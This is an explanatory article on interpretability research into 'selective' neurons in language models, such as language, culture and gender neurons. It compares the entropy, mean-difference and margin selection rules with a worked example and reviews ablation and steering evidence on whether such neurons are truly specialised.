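# Selective Neurons in Language Models: Distinct Concepts or Products of the Selection Rule

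## What a selective neuron is and how one is found

A selective neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds more to one kind of input than to others. In research on language models, the inputs are usually texts that a researcher has sorted into groups, for instance by language, gender or culture. Researchers then take the neurons whose responses differ most between groups and name them after the group they respond to most, using labels such as French neurons, feminine neurons or culture neurons. These neurons are of scientific interest because they might show where a model processes French, for example. They also have a practical use if a few thousand of them govern which language a model writes in, because an engineer can then change the language by setting those units by hand.

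Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from such a name. Much of the disagreement is over details of the measurement, so those details come first.

### The neuron and its value

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately.

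The older form of the feed-forward block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a wider list of numbers, the hidden layer. It then sets every negative entry to zero, an operation called ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. A neuron is one entry of the hidden layer, and its value for a given token is its activation. The neuron's input weights determine which vectors raise its activation, and its output weights determine what it adds to the token's vector.

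In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested gated blocks, which use two input matrices instead of one. Several of them predicted text better than the ReLU block, but Shazeer offered no explanation. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up gated blocks, the SwiGLU variant is still the most widely adopted and is used in models such as Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral.

For a single SwiGLU neuron and a token with vector x, the computation runs as follows:

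1. The gate weights give a number z = w_gate · x.
2. The function SiLU turns it into the gate value g = z · σ(z), where σ squashes any number into the range between 0 and 1.
3. A second set of input weights gives u = w_up · x.
4. The neuron adds g · u · w_out to the token's vector.

With z = 3 the gate value g is about 2.86, and with z = −1 it is about −0.27. The sign of u matters as much as the gate does. If g is 2.86 and u is −2, the product is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can push the token's vector in either direction, depending on context.

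Researchers usually say that a neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero. This convention comes from ReLU, where zero was a natural threshold because a neuron at zero contributed nothing. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which set the pattern for work on language neurons, applied the same criterion to the gate value g in gated models. Zero is still a meaningful threshold there because σ is always positive, so g has the same sign as z and is above zero when the token's vector points towards the gate weights rather than away from them.

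A SwiGLU neuron can still affect the model's output when its gate input, z, is negative. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) selected about 1% of the neurons in each layer of three models, choosing those whose gate inputs had the most irregular distributions. They then set only the negative values of z to zero in those neurons. Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply, though less in Qwen3 8B than in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Counting how often a neuron's z exceeds zero therefore misses negative values that the model relies on.

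Studies also differ in what they measure when they report that a neuron "was active". Tang and colleagues record g. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, record the product g · u for their feminine, masculine and neutral neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across seven languages and reports that g is above zero about 25% of the time and the product about 50%. Because the product's rate is close to one half in every language, it is little help in identifying the language of the input.

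### From labelled texts to French neurons

The usual pipeline has four stages: recording, scoring, selection and ablation. Tang and colleagues ran it on seven languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese). Most later studies use their version or propose a competing one.

They first fed a model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded whether each neuron's gate value was above zero for each token. A neuron's activation probability for a language is the share of that language's tokens on which its gate value was above zero. This reduces the recording to seven numbers per neuron, one for each language. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have values of 0.62 for French, 0.20 for Spanish and about 0.05 for each of the other five languages.

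A score then ranks the neurons by how uneven their seven numbers are. Tang and colleagues used the entropy rule, which they call LAPE. It ranks a neuron higher when its activation probabilities are concentrated on one or two languages. Other studies use a mean-difference rule, which measures the distance between one group's value and the neuron's average over groups, or a margin rule, which measures the gap between the highest and second-highest groups.

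Selecting neurons only by how unevenly they fire across languages would include some that almost never fire. A neuron that fired on a dozen French tokens out of 100 million, and never elsewhere, would get a perfect entropy score. Tang and colleagues therefore add an activity filter, which requires a neuron's activation probability to exceed a minimum in at least one language. They set the minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B that was 0.515, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of all tokens in some language. The filter also excludes any neuron that responds only to something rare within French, such as a particular verb ending.

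From the remaining neurons, they kept the best-scoring 1% and assigned each to every language for which it passed the filter, so one neuron can belong to several languages. In the 70B model, about 23,000 neurons produced some 34,500 assignments, only 836 of them to English. The selection rule consists of the score, activity filter, cut-off and assignment, and changing any of these can change which neurons are labelled "French".

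The 1% cut-off is a quota, so it selects the same number of neurons whatever the data look like. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, each with a hidden layer 11,008 neurons wide, according to *MCNC* (2024), a paper on model compression. That makes 352,256 neurons, of which the cut-off selects about 3,500. If someone sorted English articles at random into seven piles and labelled each pile a language, the procedure would still return about 3,500 "language neurons". The size of the set is therefore no evidence that a model contains language neurons, or that it contains few of them.

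A quota also makes each group's share depend on which other groups are included. On Llama-3.1-8B, a 1% cut with seven languages gives 4,587 neurons. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) ran the entropy rule on the same model with 21 languages; at the 1% cut, 1,492 neurons counted as Tibetan and 681 as Chinese. A neuron selected with seven languages may no longer qualify when Tibetan is added. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is relative, so it cannot determine whether a neuron has anything to do with a language if that is the only language in the data.

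The last stage, ablation, replaces the activations of the selected neurons and measures what the model loses. Tang and colleagues set the activations to zero and measured perplexity on a million fresh tokens per language. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The results form a square table with a row for each language whose neurons they zeroed and a column for each language they tested. If the French neurons matter to French and little else, the French row has one large entry, on the diagonal. Some later studies insert an average value instead of zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses the neuron's mean over the other languages, which keeps the neuron within its usual range and avoids some of the damage caused only by an unfamiliar value.

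Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, condense such a table into one number, the self-cross gap: the damage to the group for which a rule selected the neurons, minus the average damage to the other groups. They worked with questions about images from 25 cultural groups, all in English so that language would not interfere. In the model LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, removing the neurons that the entropy rule had picked for a culture cost 4.43 percentage points of accuracy on that culture's questions. That looks like a success until one sees the average cost to the other cultures, which was 4.44. The gap is practically zero, and the neurons were simply important. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B the margin rule's neurons cost their own culture 5.52 points and the others 0.64, a gap of 4.88. (Zhao and colleagues report changes in accuracy, so in their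 tables a gap of this kind has a minus sign.)

Some authors divide own damage by other damage instead of subtracting. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports ratios above 200, but those arise where the damage to other languages is around a thousandth of a unit, so tiny changes in that damage can change the ratio greatly. The difference is the safer summary, as long as the reader also sees the two numbers behind it.

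### Three claims in one phrase

"French neuron" can mean that the neuron responds more to French in these data, that it responds to French itself rather than to something that accompanies it, or that the model uses it to process French. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, but people switch between them without noticing.

A neuron is selective for French if it responds more to French than to the other languages in the data. This is a claim about measurement, and activation probabilities are enough to support it. The preference should also appear in held-out texts, which were not used to select the neuron, and should exceed what the same procedure finds when the labels are shuffled. These checks matter more when there is less data. With 100 million tokens per language, chance errors in an activation probability are tiny. Zhao and colleagues typically had between 100 and 200 questions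 for selection per pairing of country and language, and recorded activations only on those the model answered correctly, roughly half. With so few questions behind each estimate, the top 1% of several hundred thousand estimates is bound to include some neurons whose apparent preference is due to chance.

It is harder to establish that the neuron responds to French itself. French Wikipedia also differs from English Wikipedia in its accents, proper names and article topics, and any of these confounds could drive the response. The French neuron that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also fires on French names in non-French text, which led them to ask what "French" should cover. More text of the same kind cannot separate the language from a confound; that requires holding the language fixed while varying the confound. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues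 (2026) did this for script in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They transliterated Hindi and other languages into Latin letters, applied the entropy rule to both versions of the same sentences, and got largely different neurons. This suggests that many "Hindi neurons" depend on the Devanagari script.

Testing whether the model uses a neuron requires intervening on it, because a neuron can track French reliably even if nothing downstream depends on it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads, points out that finding readable information at some site does not show that the model uses it there, and that damage from removing a component does not identify what information the component carried. Ablation, which removes neurons' contribution, therefore cannot replace the comparison of scripts, because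 ablating neurons that respond to Devanagari would hurt Hindi too. The damage also has to be compared with a baseline, usually the damage from ablating randomly drawn neurons matched to the selected ones in number, layer and activity. The effect can vary greatly between models. When Gurnee and colleagues set a single French neuron to zero, the model's error on French text (its loss) rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

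A neuron is specialised only if it is selective on new data, it is selective for the named concept rather than a correlate, and the model uses it for that concept. Many papers establish that a neuron is selective on new data and test with some care whether the model uses it, but assume that it is selective for the concept itself.

There are four main explanations for what the pipeline finds. The first is that the neurons are specialised. Tang and colleagues, for example, attribute most of a model's proficiency in a language to a small subset of its neurons. The second is that the neurons are products of the selection rule. To check for this, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests whether a chosen set is unique and stable, and whether removing it has a larger effect than removing random neurons from the same layers. The third is that the structure is real but misnamed,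 as when neurons named after a language respond to its script. The fourth is that the single neuron is the wrong unit, because a model can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them, which is called superposition.

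## How entropy, mean difference and margin rank the same neurons differently

Most selection rules start from the same table, with a row for each neuron, a column for each group and an activation probability in each cell. The rules differ in how they turn a row into a score. Zhao and colleagues compared four scores in their study of culture neurons. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, applied the same four scores to neurons that respond to emotions in speech.

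### The four formulas

Let p_k be a neuron's activation probability for group k, and K the number of groups.

The baseline scores each neuron for group k by its activation probability on that group, p_k. A neuron that fires often on the group therefore scores high, even if it fires just as often on all the others.

The entropy rule first divides each probability by the sum over all groups, q_k = p_k / Σ p_j, so that the results add up to one. The score is then

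H = −Σ q_k ln q_k

where a group on which the neuron never fires contributes nothing. H is zero for a neuron that fires on one group only, and it reaches its maximum of ln K for a neuron that fires equally often on all of them. The rule therefore selects the lowest scores. If every group supplies the same number of tokens, q_k is also the probability that a token came from group k, given that the neuron fired on it. H measures how uncertain an observer would still be about the group after seeing the neuron fire.

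The mean-difference rule scores a neuron for group k by |p_k − p̄|, where p̄ is the neuron's average over all K groups. A neuron scores high for a group if its firing there is far from that average.

The margin rule scores a neuron by subtracting its second-highest group probability from its highest, p_(1) − p_(2). The score counts only towards the top group, and groups ranked third or lower do not affect it. Zhao and colleagues introduced this rule for culture neurons under the name ConAct. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) adopts it as the default because interventions on the neurons it selected had stronger effects than interventions on those selected by the other three rules.

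Entropy depends only on the ratios between a neuron's firing levels for different groups. If its firing doubles for every group, entropy stays the same, while the deviation and the margin both double.

### Four neurons and three winners

Four invented neurons and four groups are enough to make the rules disagree.

| Neuron | A | B | C | D | Entropy (low is better) | Deviation for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
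| N1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| N2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.36 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| N3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.345 | 0.02 |
| N4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0 |

Entropy ranks N1 first because the neuron fires only on tokens from A, even though it fires on just one in 25 of them.

The mean-difference rule ranks N3 first for group A. N3 fires on 70% of A's tokens, and its average over the four groups is 35.5%, a gap of 34.5 percentage points. Most of that gap comes from C and D, where N3 almost never fires. N3 fires almost as often on B as on A.

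The margin rule ranks N2 first because N2 fires on A 30 percentage points more often than on any other group. But N2 also fires on more than half of the tokens in every group, so its entropy is 1.36, close to the maximum of 1.39, and the entropy rule ranks it last. When N2 fires, the chance that the token came from A is only 35%, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Plain activation probability also ranks N2 first for A, and it ranks N2 first for D because no other neuron in the table fires on D more than 2% of the time. A neuron that fires often everywhere can top several lists under this rule, which is why researchers treat the rule as a baseline.

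A neuron with a large margin must also have a large deviation, though the table doesn't make this obvious. A neuron's average over K groups can be no higher than if every group below the top one equalled the runner-up, so its deviation for the top group is at least (K − 1)/K times its margin. With four groups, N2's margin of 0.30 guarantees a deviation of at least 0.225, and the actual figure is 0.25. The two rules differ on neurons that respond to two or more groups, such as N3, which has a large deviation but almost no margin.

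Zhao and colleagues gave a different reason for preferring the margin. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, about 12% and 10% of neurons had a standard deviation across cultures that exceeded their mean, against 0.03% in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They inferred that in the first two models a large distance from the mean might reflect general variability rather than specialisation. But comparing a neuron's standard deviation with its mean is a poor way to detect that problem. Among the four example neurons, only N1 has a standard deviation above its mean (0.017 against 0.010), because it hardly ever fires. Deviation from the mean and the margin both already give such a neuron a low score. In absolute terms, the average spread across cultures was slightly larger in LLaVA (0.020) than in Qwen (0.015). N3 is better evidence for the margin rule than these variance figures.

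### Neurons that fire too rarely, or never

N1 is one of the rarely firing neurons that get a perfect entropy score, which is possible because the formula is insensitive to absolute levels. *Promoter features related to tissue specificity as measured by Shannon entropy*, an earlier study of which genes are active in which tissues, uses the same formula and notes this limitation.

At Tang and colleagues' threshold of 0.515, the activity filter removes N1, which entropy would otherwise rank first. Entropy then ranks the other three neurons in the order N3, N4, N2. N2 is still last, although the margin rule ranks it first.

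Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, describe the entropy rule as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Setting the filter at the 95th percentile gave them a minimum activation probability of 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. The percentile is calculated from the activation probabilities of all neurons for all groups, so the minimum also shifts when a researcher adds or drops a group.

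A filter near one half suits a property present in nearly every token, such as language, but it suits gender poorly. In You and colleagues' larger dataset, sentences average 19 or 20 tokens and contain one gendered term and at least one pronoun. A neuron that fired only on those two words would have an activation probability of about 0.1. You and colleagues would keep it because they set their minimum at 0.08, but Tang and colleagues' filter would remove it whatever its score.

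The mean-difference rule has a different weakness. It can select a neuron for a group on which that neuron rarely or never fires. N4 fires on 60% of the tokens in A, B and C and never on D. Its average is 0.45, so its deviation for D is also 0.45. This is the largest deviation among the four neurons, so the rule ranks N4 as the top "D neuron". For C, the rule picks N3, which fires on 2% of C's tokens and deviates by 0.335. An activity filter does not help, because both neurons fire often enough on other groups to pass.

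This follows from taking the absolute value, and researchers who use the rule know about it. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman describe its top neurons as firing significantly more or less often for the given emotion, and *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also mentions deviation "in either direction".

There is some reason to select N4 for D, because its inactivity carries information about D that later layers could use. But most readers would expect a "D neuron" to fire more on D, not less. Selecting N4 would also complicate the ablation, because setting it to zero changes little on D, where its gate value is never positive, and much more on the other three groups. Dropping the absolute value solves the problem, because all four neurons fire less on D than on average and the rule would therefore select none of them for D.

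### The list of groups

Every score except plain activation probability compares a group with the other groups in the study. Suppose a researcher adds a fifth group, E, which resembles A, and N2 fires on 88% of E's tokens. N2 responds to A as before, but its margin falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

The other scores are affected less. N2's deviation for A falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. Its entropy rises from 1.36 to 1.58, but the maximum also rises, from ln 4 to ln 5, so N2 stays at about 98% of the maximum. The margin rule is the most sensitive to one close neighbour because it depends only on the gap to the runner-up.

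Removing a group can have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. Without B, N3's activation probabilities are 0.70, 0.02 and 0.02. Its margin rises from 0.02 to 0.68 and its entropy falls from 0.82 to 0.25. N3 now scores highly as an A neuron under every rule, but this agreement depends on leaving B out of the comparison.

Natural languages include many such neighbours. When Gurgurov and colleagues ran the entropy rule on 21 languages, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about three quarters of each language's set. In a study with Swedish as the only Scandinavian language, many of those 290 would appear selective for Swedish alone. When both languages are included, the entropy rule can assign one neuron to both, whereas the margin rule either assigns it to one of them or scores it too low to be selected.

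Kargaran and colleagues ran the entropy rule on English and eleven programming languages, and found neurons whose removal hurt English while leaving the programming languages largely intact. They note that isolating one language this way is difficult among natural languages. This is probably because English differs more from Rust and PHP than from French, although the models in these studies also differ in part. Among the programming languages, the rule had the most difficulty separating neurons for C# and Java in Llama 3.1 8B, where the internal representations of these two were most closely aligned with the others.

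Merging groups can also change which neurons are selected. The 25 cultures in Zhao and colleagues' study include one group for India, which pools six country-language pairs, and one for seven Spanish-speaking countries. Pooling removes similar groups from the comparison, so margins can be larger. When Zhao and colleagues treated the six Indian groups separately, removing the neurons selected for a group changed accuracy on that group's questions by between -3 and +4 points.

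A study that reports French neurons should therefore list the languages it compared along with the neuron count, and ideally show how adding or removing the language closest to French changes the selection.

### A rule is a pipeline

Two studies can use the same entropy formula and still select neurons differently. In the original version, a neuron that remains after the filter and the 1% cut is assigned to every language on which it passes the threshold, so N3 would be both an A neuron and a B neuron.

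The order of the steps also matters. Gurgurov and colleagues state that they filter first and make the cut afterwards. If a researcher who wanted to keep one neuron made the cut first, they would select N1, and the filter would then remove it, leaving no neurons. Filtering first would select N3.

In their culture study, Zhao and colleagues instead use entropy only to narrow the candidates. After the same 95th-percentile filter, they form a pool of low-entropy neurons, at most five times as large as the set they want for one culture. For each culture separately, they then choose the neurons with the highest activation probability from this pool.

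If the pool in the four-neuron example has room for two neurons, N3 and N4 enter it. N3 then becomes the neuron for A and B, and N4 becomes the neuron for C. N3 also becomes the neuron for D, where its value is 0.02 and N4's is 0. The original version would have left D without a neuron, because neither candidate reaches the threshold on D. A real pool holds thousands of neurons, so the result will seldom be this extreme, but a quota for each group means that every group gets neurons.

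Zhao and colleagues select 1% of all neurons for each of 25 cultures. The entropy version draws all 25 sets from a pool of at most 5% of the neurons, so each pool neuron belongs to at least five sets on average. Sets that overlap this much will tend to do similar damage to every culture, which may partly explain this version's near-zero self-cross gap. The margin rule assigns each neuron to only one culture, so its sets cannot overlap. If each culture leads on enough neurons to fill its quota, the rule labels a quarter of the network, or about 130,000 of the 530,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

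Tang and colleagues, by contrast, select 1% of neurons for all seven languages together. Kargaran and colleagues compute the average number per language, about 400, and select that many for each so that the languages are easier to compare. Selecting "the top 1%" can thus mean selecting very different numbers of neurons, and comparing the entropy rule with the margin rule partly compares their quotas and how they assign neurons to languages.

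### Combined scores

Some researchers try to reward several properties in one score. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from its entropy:

score = H − λ · max p_k

Lower scores are again better. The second term favors neurons that fire often on at least one language, so it partly acts as an activity filter. The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two properties. In the four-neuron example, N1 ranks first when λ is below about 1.24, N3 when it is between 1.24 and 2.71, and N2 when it is above 2.71. Depending on λ, the formula can therefore pick the same top neuron as the entropy rule, the mean-difference rule or the margin rule.

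Zhang and colleagues set λ automatically to exclude neurons that fire often on every language. They also replace the single label with a count of the languages on which a neuron exceeds a threshold. A neuron is language-specific if it exceeds the threshold on one language, language-related if it does so on several, and general if it does so on all of them. With a threshold of 0.515, N3 is related to A and B, and N4 is related to A, B and C. N2, which the margin rule ranks as the best A neuron, is general, so this scheme links it to D as much as to A.

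You and colleagues built a more elaborate score in 2026 for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons, which they call a combined exclusivity score. For each neuron it compares one gender with the other two pooled together, using three measures:

1. Cohen's d, the difference between the two mean activations divided by their pooled standard deviation: d = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √((σ_g² + σ_rest²)/2).
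2. The difference in log-odds of firing: Δ = ln(p_g / (1 − p_g)) − ln(p_rest / (1 − p_rest)).
3. The relative difference in mean activation: r = (μ_g − μ_rest) / (|μ_rest| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

They normalise each measure across neurons and combine the three into one score. They assign a neuron to the gender with the highest score if the neuron also clears several thresholds. The defaults are 0.5 for d, 0.7 for Δ and 0.08 for the minimum activation probability.

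Two of the three measures use the size of the activation as well as its sign. This helps because You and colleagues record the product g · u, whose sign alone did little to distinguish languages. Rules that compare the full distribution of activation values use even more of the information in those values.

Another advantage of the fixed thresholds over a quota is that the number of selected neurons can vary. In Llama 3.1 the rule found very few neurons on the smaller of the two datasets. A quota would have hidden that result, although You and colleagues suspect that the small dataset also made the selection noisier.

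Pooling the other groups brings back the difficulty with N3. A neuron that responds to gendered words of either kind might fire on 60% of feminine, 55% of masculine and 5% of neutral tokens. Its log-odds difference is about 1.25 for feminine and 0.93 for masculine, both above the threshold of 0.7. But the assignment step allows only one group per neuron, so this one counts as exclusively feminine because its firing rate is five points higher for feminine tokens than for masculine ones, although "gendered" would describe it better.

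The evidence for these thresholds is weak. You et al. tried five or six values for each and measured how masking changed the share of feminine words when the model rewrote sentences in feminine form. The default setting raised the share by 0.07 percentage points. As the threshold for d increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the change rose from 0.01 to 0.07, fell to −0.01, then rose to 0.02. These effects are so small and irregular that they give little reason to prefer one value over its neighbours.

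### What disagreement between the rules proves

The scores rank the neurons differently because they measure different things. Entropy measures how well a neuron's firing identifies the group, mean difference measures how unusual a group is for the neuron, and margin measures how far the top group leads the next one. The table is therefore consistent, even though N1 ranks first by entropy, N3 by mean difference and N2 by margin. If a paper calls its neurons "culture neurons" without giving the selection rule, readers can't tell which of these properties was measured.

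Even when the rules disagree about many neurons, they can still find real selectivity. A fifth neuron in the original table that fired on 90% of A's tokens and never on B, C or D would have an entropy of zero, a deviation for A of 0.675 and a margin of 0.90. Once the filter had removed N1, all three rules would rank it first. A model could contain such neurons even if researchers disagreed about most of their selections, because a quota of thousands will include weaker cases such as N2 and N3 after the clear ones run out. Disagreement does show that many of the selected neurons are less clearly selective than the fifth neuron. The simplest check is to publish the activation probabilities behind each label, so that readers can tell neurons like N2 from neurons like N3.

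Biologists have faced the same situation with genes. *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics* compared rival measures and judged one called Tau the best overall. It found that another performed similarly, and that counting the tissues in which a gene is active worked well only with a properly chosen threshold. The study also reports that tissue specificity is largely conserved between corresponding genes in humans and mice. No scoring formula could have produced that pattern by itself, so it is evidence that tissue specificity is real even though the measures differ.

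Agreement between the rules would not establish that the neurons represent distinct concepts. All four scores are computed from the same table of activation probabilities, so a confound or chance error in the table affects them all.

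## The case that selective neurons are specialised

Researchers who believe that selective neurons are specialised rely on interventions, because comparing the scores cannot show whether the model uses the selected neurons. They pick neurons by activation alone, without looking at how well the model predicts text in any language. Then they switch the neurons off, or force them on, and record how the output changes. If removing the "French" neurons makes the model worse at predicting French text and leaves other languages mostly intact, that result supports the label with evidence that was not used to select the neurons.

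Neurons that are selective only because of how they were scored should fail this test. If the groups were random piles of English articles, the entropy rule would still select its full quota of neurons, but removing those selected for pile 3 should not hurt the model's performance on new articles from pile 3 more than on new articles from pile 5.

### Damage that follows the labels

Tang and colleagues first ran this test by zeroing the neurons selective for each of their seven languages, one language at a time. They measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which neither LLaMA-2 nor BLOOM had seen in training. In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the large rises in perplexity were in the language whose neurons had been zeroed. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed the same pattern.

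Other selection rules with the same 1% quota did worse. When Tang and colleagues computed the entropy from average activation values instead of activation probabilities, the damage spread to other languages, for example from Indonesian neurons to Spanish text. Two more rules gave no clear diagonal: picking neurons that fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens, and picking individual weights by how much they changed during fine-tuning on a single language. A 1% quota therefore does not produce the diagonal by itself. This supports the case for specialisation, but only for neurons chosen by a suitable rule.

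Removing Chinese neurons also made the model worse at Japanese, and vice versa. About a quarter of the neurons selected for these two languages were the same. When Tang and colleagues relaxed the cut-off and removed more French neurons, Spanish was the only other language at which the model got much worse. Supporters can take this as a sign that similar languages share neurons, although Chinese and Japanese mainly share written characters.

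In a test closer to everyday use, Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. The Chinese answers averaged 4.30 with the model intact, 4.18 with random neurons turned off and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons turned off. When another language's neurons were turned off instead, the Chinese average was between 3.21 and 3.93. This comparison is more demanding than the one with random neurons because the other languages' neurons passed the same activity filter and are also concentrated in the first and last layers, whereas randomly chosen neurons would normally be spread over all 80.

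The full results are less tidy than the Chinese figures. The table below gives the points lost, calculated from the published scores.

| Neurons removed | Loss in own language | Average loss in the other five | Self-cross gap | Largest loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | 1.36 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.09 (French) |
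| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.62 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 1.09 (Chinese) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.02 (Spanish) |

Every gap is positive, and each of the six languages got its lowest score when its own neurons were off. But turning off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score more than the Spanish score, and turning off the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score more than the Japanese score. Turning off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish and French scores slightly more than the Vietnamese score, which is hard to explain by kinship between the languages. Removing random neurons changed the scores by between −0.17 and +0.26, so the Vietnamese gap of 0.34 is not far above the noise.

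In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) repeated the experiment with Chinese and English in 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing English neurons hurt Chinese more than English.

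That result is weaker evidence against specialisation than it appears. If any damage impairs Chinese more than English, Chinese neurons will look very selective and English neurons hardly selective at all. Adding the two differences together cancels this extra fragility if it is constant, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models.

A bigger difficulty is how Wu and colleagues picked the neurons. Their main ranking multiplies each activation by its gradient, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the prediction error. Removing neurons that rank high for Chinese is therefore already expected to worsen predictions in Chinese. The test sentences were new, but the argument that selection used only activations doesn't apply to this ranking. It does apply to their second ranking, which uses the difference in activation between the languages. With that ranking, the Chinese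 neurons were significantly selective in seven of nine models, and so were the English ones.

Zeroing a small set of parameters can also damage a model broadly. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), zeroing the top 1% of parameters in a region shared by several languages raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while doing the same in a language-specific region caused narrower damage.

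### Forcing neurons on

Supporters give a lot of weight to steering experiments, in which researchers increase the activations of selective neurons. Removing neurons can harm a model's performance in a language for many reasons, but it is harder to see how increasing the activations of "Chinese" neurons would make a model write fluent Chinese by accident.

LLaMA-2 70B often replied in the wrong language. Only 40% of its answers to Indonesian questions were in Indonesian, but this rose to 99% after Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%. GPT-4's ratings of the content also went up slightly in five of the six languages, so the steering didn't make the answers worse. Steering doesn't depend on the entropy rule. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, describes a 2024 approach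 that trains classifiers on neuron activations, ranks the neurons by how well they distinguish languages, and steers by replacing their values.

In 2025, Gurgurov and colleagues tried to force Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions in a different language, which is harder than getting it to answer in the language of the question. They asked it six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and added to each neuron for the target language its average activation on text in that language. Earlier methods had replaced the activation with a constant, which erases the variation from token to token. A separate classifier identified the language of the answer.

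Forcing succeeded 42% of the time with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%. Overwriting activations instead of adding to them lowered the success rates to 36% and 43%. Adding the target's activations without switching off the source language gave 31% and 43%. With 21 languages to choose from, a rate near one half is far above chance, but forcing often failed to override the language of the question. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were comparatively easy to force, while results were inconsistent for languages with little training data.

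Gurgurov and colleagues also activated language neurons during translation, question answering and two other tasks. The gains were modest and were usually largest when the neurons belonged to the language of the task or a close relative. Other gains fit the neurons' language labels poorly, since some Romance and Germanic languages gained from Chinese and Tibetan neurons, and Hindi and Urdu gained from almost every set. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that some of these neurons serve several functions.

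Gurgurov and colleagues also asked the model English questions while suppressing the neurons of one major language after another. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian, and without its French neurons as well, it answered mostly in Russian. Setting the neurons to zero did not produce this apparent ranking of languages inside the model. They had to be set to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, but SiLU never returns a value below about −0.28. If Gurgurov and colleagues replaced the gate values, as Tang and colleagues did, they used values that no text could produce, which may account for part of the effect.

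Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report success rates of about 90%, but for a weaker kind of success. They took factual sentences with the answer missing and compared two probabilities, one for the answer in the sentence's own language and one for the same answer in the target language. A trial counted as a success if amplifying the target's neurons shifted the balance towards the target by any amount:

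[log p(target answer) − log p(source answer)] with amplification > the same difference without it

An increase in the target word's probability from one in a million to two in a million would therefore count, although the model would still almost never write the word. Random fluctuation would score about 50%, and most results between Indonesian and Malay were close to that. Rahmanisa and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two languages. Their comparison with neurons that were active on every sentence of a language is more informative. Many of those neurons are also active for other languages, and they steered the model less reliably than the neurons selected by entropy.

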